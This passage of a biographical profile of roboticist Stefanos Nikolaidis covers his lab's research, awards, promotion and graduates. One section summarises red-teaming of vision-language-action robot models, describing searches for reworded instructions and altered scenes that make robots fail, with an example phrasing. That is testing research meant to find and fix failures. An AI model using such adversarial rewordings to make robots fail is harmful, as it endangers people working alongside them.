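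The researchers used recorded games to sort players' strategies into types, and trained an agent to work with each type. When the agent meets a new partner, it first gives every type equal weight. After each move, it raises the weight of the types that predicted the move well and lowers the others. It then takes a small share of the total weight and spreads it equally over all the types, so that it can recover quickly if its partner changes strategy. With three types and a share of 6%, for instance, no type's weight can fall below 2%. The agent outperformed existing agents in tests with unfamiliar software partners and in an online study with people.

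### Finding instructions that make robots fail

In 2026, the lab applied its search methods to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. These models can be very sensitive to wording. *Red-Teaming Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Prompt Generation* (Srikanth, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can follow the instruction "push coke can" but misses the can when told to "meticulously exert force upon the aluminum beverage container".

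Their method, Q-DIG, has an archive with one cell for each of eight styles, such as slang, uncommon words or needless step-by-step detail. An AI model that can see the scene rewrites a stored instruction in a new style. The robot tries the new instruction several times in simulation, and a language model assigns it to a cell. The instruction scores *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the robot's probability of success. This score is highest when the robot succeeds half the time and zero when it always fails, which discourages instructions that no longer describe the task.

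On LIBERO, a set of simulated robot tasks, Q-DIG's instructions covered 97% of the styles on average, compared with 36% for simple rephrasing and 33% for an earlier method called Embodied Red Teaming (ERT). Participants in a 40-person study ranked Q-DIG's instructions as the most human-like of the three, but when they rated each instruction separately, Q-DIG's did not score significantly higher than those from simple rephrasing.

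Srikanth and colleagues then retrained three robot models on the instructions from each method. These are the average success rates (%) on the original instructions and on new ones from all three methods:

| Robot model | Before retraining | Rephrasing | ERT | Q-DIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 76.9 | 55.8 | 87.3 | 82.1 |
| π0.5 | 76.8 | 82.6 | 82.4 | 82.3 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 33.9 | 42.5 | 36.8 | 49.4 |

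Q-DIG improved all three models but was clearly the best choice for only one. In a second simulator, it raised OpenVLA-OFT's success rate from 37.0% to 52.2%, while simple rephrasing raised it to 60.5%. The results therefore support Q-DIG more as a way to find varied failures than as a way to fix them. On a real arm, it raised the number of successes in 10 attempts from 0 to 7 with one new instruction for pushing the can, and from 8 to 9 with another.

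In *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation* (October 2026), Zhao, Chen and colleagues kept the instruction fixed and varied the scene instead. Their search changes 25 numbers that set some of the colours and the positions of the objects, camera and light. It ignores scenes in which the robot fails all four attempts, because the researchers retrain the robot on its successful attempts. Nikolaidis had suggested in his 2024 review that archives of failures could serve as training data in this way.

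The π0.5 model succeeded in 98% of attempts at the standard tasks but only 38% in difficult scenes that the search had found and the researchers had set aside for testing. Retraining raised its success rate in the difficult scenes to 82% and lowered it on the standard tasks to 96%. The weaker π0-FAST model improved only from 55% to 56% in the difficult scenes and fell from 97% to 90% on the standard tasks.

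## What awards has he received, and what is his position now?

In 2022, Nikolaidis won two early-career awards, one from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) for scenario generation and one from the instrument maker Agilent for his work on collaborative robots. He was an assistant professor at the time. He is now Fluor Early Career Chair in Engineering and Associate Professor of Computer Science, according to USC's *Faculty Directory*.

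### The NSF CAREER award

In 2022, Nikolaidis received a CAREER award from the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds research. These awards go to early-career faculty members who could become role models in research and education. He was one of eight assistant professors at USC's Viterbi School of Engineering to receive one in what the school called a record year.

His project, "Enhancing the Robustness of Human-Robot Interactions via Automatic Scenario Generation", is about searching simulations for situations in which robots fail. He and Fontaine had published on this in 2020, before the award. Nikolaidis told USC Viterbi that failures badly damage people's trust in a robot, which makes robustness important for more than safety.

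Doctoral students Varun Bhatt, Matthew Fontaine, Heramb Nemlekar and Bryon Tjanaka worked on the project. They and Nikolaidis presented early results in a poster, *CAREER* (Bhatt, Fontaine and colleagues). Some results came from video games, where the researchers generated mazes and Mario levels that made software players behave in specified ways. The search problem is much the same as with robots.

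The award number is 2145077, according to the project's entry in an NSF-linked research archive, *CAREER* (Nikolaidis, Bhatt and colleagues, 2023). USC Viterbi's announcement gives the amount for only one of the eight awards, Niema Pahlevan's, which is $500,000 over five years. Nikolaidis's award may be similar in size, but the announcement doesn't confirm that.

The project also included a plan to teach robotics and artificial intelligence to students in South Los Angeles, in connection with USC Viterbi's K-12 STEM Center. The lab had already hosted some high school students through SHINE, a program that brings them into USC Viterbi's research. The lab's members page lists two SHINE participants a year from 2020 to 2022 and none after that, so it doesn't show whether the South Los Angeles plan went ahead.

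### The Agilent award

Agilent makes analytical instruments and laboratory equipment. It gives its Early Career Professor Award to one professor a year, for work on a topic the company chooses. From 2014 to 2023, every topic was in biology or medicine, such as genome editing or the human microbiome, except in 2022. That year's topic was artificial intelligence and machine vision for collaborative robots, or "cobots", in manufacturing.

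The award was worth $120,000 over two years, according to MIT's notice to its researchers, *Agilent Early Career Professor Award* (Singh, 2022). Agilent paid the money to the winner's university in the professor's name and did not restrict it to a particular project. The winner could use some or all of it to buy Agilent products at half price. Agilent offered the same sum in the 2024 round, according to its terms for that year.

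Nikolaidis's team planned to use the award to develop algorithms for robots that support workers in large-scale manufacturing. Agilent (2022) hoped that collaborative robots would improve its factories after the pandemic disrupted the supply of parts and the delivery of instruments. Nikolaidis looked forward to testing and deploying robots with Agilent's experts. These were plans in July 2022, and they don't show that any of his lab's robots reached an Agilent production line.

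Satyandra Gupta, a USC professor of mechanical engineering and computer science, was one of his nominators. The two had been working together to bring human-robot collaboration into assembly and disassembly at USC's Center for Advanced Manufacturing, according to USC Viterbi (2022). Candidates for the award needed to have finished their doctorates in January 2012 or later. Nikolaidis had finished his less than five years before he won.

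The award shows that Agilent, a manufacturer with a practical use for collaborative robots, thought well of his research. It doesn't support the claim by the engineering school's dean, Yannis Yortsos, that it made Nikolaidis "the preeminent early career faculty in the world in this area". Agilent chose among nominees on one fairly narrow topic, and MIT, for example, could nominate only two people. His biographies also often call him the award's "sole recipient", which is true but not unusual, because Agilent has had a single winner every year since at least 2014.

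Agilent said it chose him for his focus on developing intuitive collaborative robots. In a biography on its website, Agilent also credited him with two achievements as a student: the first research to stress the importance of learning people's preferences in collaborative tasks, and the mathematical foundations of a new subfield in which robots actively influence their partners. As the award's sponsor, Agilent has a reason to praise him, and claims to have been first are hard to check.

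According to Agilent's biography, Nikolaidis worked as a researcher at Square Enix in Tokyo. The ScholarLink profile also lists this job, but Agilent is a better source because a company announcing a prize would normally get such details from the winner. The biography gives no dates for the job.

### Best-paper awards and nominations

According to the ICAROS lab, Nikolaidis's research has received "best paper awards and nominations" from four conferences: HRI (the main conference on human-robot interaction), IROS (intelligent robots and systems), GECCO (genetic and evolutionary computation) and ISR (the International Symposium on Robotics). The phrase doesn't separate awards from nominations, so it can't be used to count either.

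Nikolaidis received the Best Enabling Technologies Paper Award at HRI, according to a profile on USC Today, the university's news site, which doesn't name the paper or the year. At HRI in March 2025, the study in which people designed signals for the Kuri robot was a finalist for best technical paper, and the paper on the soft gripper for hair care was a finalist for best systems paper. Nathaniel Dennler, then a doctoral student in the lab, co-wrote both.

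His biographies do not name the papers recognised at IROS, GECCO and ISR. The IROS and ISR honours date from July 2022 or earlier, because USC Viterbi mentioned them when he won the Agilent award. USC Viterbi did not mention the GECCO recognition then, so it probably came later.

Agilent also lists an oral presentation at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as recognition. This was most likely for *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (2021), the paper on using gradients to speed up the search, since the lab's press page includes an article on USC's papers at NeurIPS that year.

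In April 2016, while a doctoral student at Carnegie Mellon, Nikolaidis presented a research demonstration to Hillary Clinton, the former secretary of state and then a presidential candidate. USC Today mentions the demonstration alongside his HRI award but doesn't describe it.

### Promotion, tenure and the Fluor chair

Nikolaidis became an associate professor after October 4, 2022, when the Daily Trojan still called him an assistant professor. The latest possible date is less certain, but he was already listed as an associate professor in a version of the USC School of Advanced Computing's *Faculty Directory* that dates from before the school took its present name.

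The School of Advanced Computing's directory is the older of the two, since it lists several of his colleagues at a lower rank. Mukund Raghothaman, for instance, who won a CAREER award in the same year as Nikolaidis, is an assistant professor there and an associate professor in the current directory. Neither directory is dated, so they show the order of Nikolaidis's titles but not the year he was promoted.

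He almost certainly has tenure, although neither directory explicitly lists him as tenured. In American universities, promotion from assistant to associate professor usually brings tenure. The older directory lists another associate professor as "on the tenure track", which implies that this person did not yet have tenure, and it marks other kinds of post with words such as "research", "adjunct" or "practice". Nikolaidis's title has none of these qualifications.

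He probably also received the Fluor Early Career Chair after July 2022, because neither USC Viterbi nor Agilent mentioned it when announcing his award. Both directories include it in his title. Some web pages reflect neither change, including the USC Today profile, which still calls him an assistant professor.

### USC's new school of computing

The School of Advanced Computing is now the USC Stevens School of Computing and AI. Its directory lists computer scientists, electrical and computer engineers, and teachers of applied computing, as well as professors who work mainly in other fields, such as psychology or architecture. Nikolaidis's title is the same under both names, so the renaming does not seem to have affected his post.

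The new Stevens school has not replaced USC Viterbi. *AI Platform Earns VA Approval to Support Veterans* (Bathurst, 2026) describes one of USC's research institutes as belonging to both schools, and Nikolaidis appears to belong to both as well. He is in the Stevens directory, but his chair is "in Engineering" and USC Viterbi hired him, so he can reasonably be described as a professor at either. It is less clear whether Stevens is formally part of USC Viterbi or a separate school that shares staff with it.

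USC still has departments after the reorganisation. The one for his field is the Thomas Lord Department of Computer Science, a name that appears in *USC Studies Aim to Advance Self-Driving Cars, Transform Robot Brains*, from the USC Information Sciences Institute.

### Archimedes and other posts

Archimedes, a Greek research unit that the European Union funds through Greece's national recovery plan, also lists Nikolaidis among its researchers. His profile there gives USC as his institution and no separate title at Archimedes, which suggests an outside affiliation rather than a second job. The profile includes no start date or description of his work for the unit.

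His biographies from USC, Agilent and Archimedes mention no editorial posts or roles in organising conferences. The ICAROS lab's list of press coverage includes an article about the 2025 Robotics: Science and Systems conference, held at USC. This doesn't show that Nikolaidis helped to run the event, since the lab's connection to it could be that its members presented research. Professors at his stage often do editorial or organising work without listing it in a short biography.

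### The lab in December 2026

Besides Nikolaidis, the ICAROS lab's page lists two doctoral students, one master's student and two undergraduates. The doctoral students are Saeed Hedayatian, who developed the SQUAD algorithm with Nikolaidis, and Shihan Zhao, who worked on finding scenes that make robots fail. Both list quality diversity optimization as a main interest. The master's student, Danmu Agu, works on vision-language-action models.

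The lab was larger until recently. Seven of its doctoral students graduated in 2025 and 2026, more than in all the previous years together. The page lists these doctoral graduates and their jobs:

| Graduate | Year | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Varun Bhatt | 2026 | Research engineer, Waymo |
| Yuming Gu | 2026 | Applied scientist, Adobe |
| Sophie Hsu | 2026 | Research engineer, Zoox |
| Robby Costales | 2025 | None listed |
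| Nathaniel Dennler | 2025 | Postdoctoral researcher, MIT |
| Matthew Fontaine | 2025 | Research scientist, Lila Sciences |
| Bryon Tjanaka | 2025 | Research engineer, Waymo |
| Aniruddh Puranic | 2024 | Postdoctoral researcher, University of Maryland |
| Hejia Zhang | 2024 | Staff research scientist, NIO USA |
| Zimo Li | 2023 | Start-up in Los Angeles |
| Heramb Nemlekar | 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, Virginia Tech |
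| Sherdil Niyaz (visiting) | 2022 | Motion planning engineer, Motional |
| Jiali Duan (co-advised) | 2020 | Researcher, Apple |

Niyaz was a student at the University of Washington, where he worked with Srinivasa, Nikolaidis's doctoral adviser. Duan's other adviser was C.-C. Jay Kuo, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science at USC. Duan is the only person the page marks as co-advised, but Nikolaidis may have shared other students with colleagues. Dennler, for example, also did research with Maja Matarić.

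Five of the thirteen went to companies that work on vehicles. Waymo, Zoox and Motional develop self-driving cars, and NIO makes electric ones. Bhatt's and Tjanaka's experience of searching for failures in simulation applies easily to self-driving cars, because looking for their failures on real roads is dangerous. Three others took postdoctoral posts at universities.

Fontaine, who wrote several of the lab's search papers with Nikolaidis, won USC's PhD Achievement Award and the best dissertation award from SIGEVO, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on genetic and evolutionary computation. Dennler was one of five finalists for the engineering school's dissertation prize in 2025.
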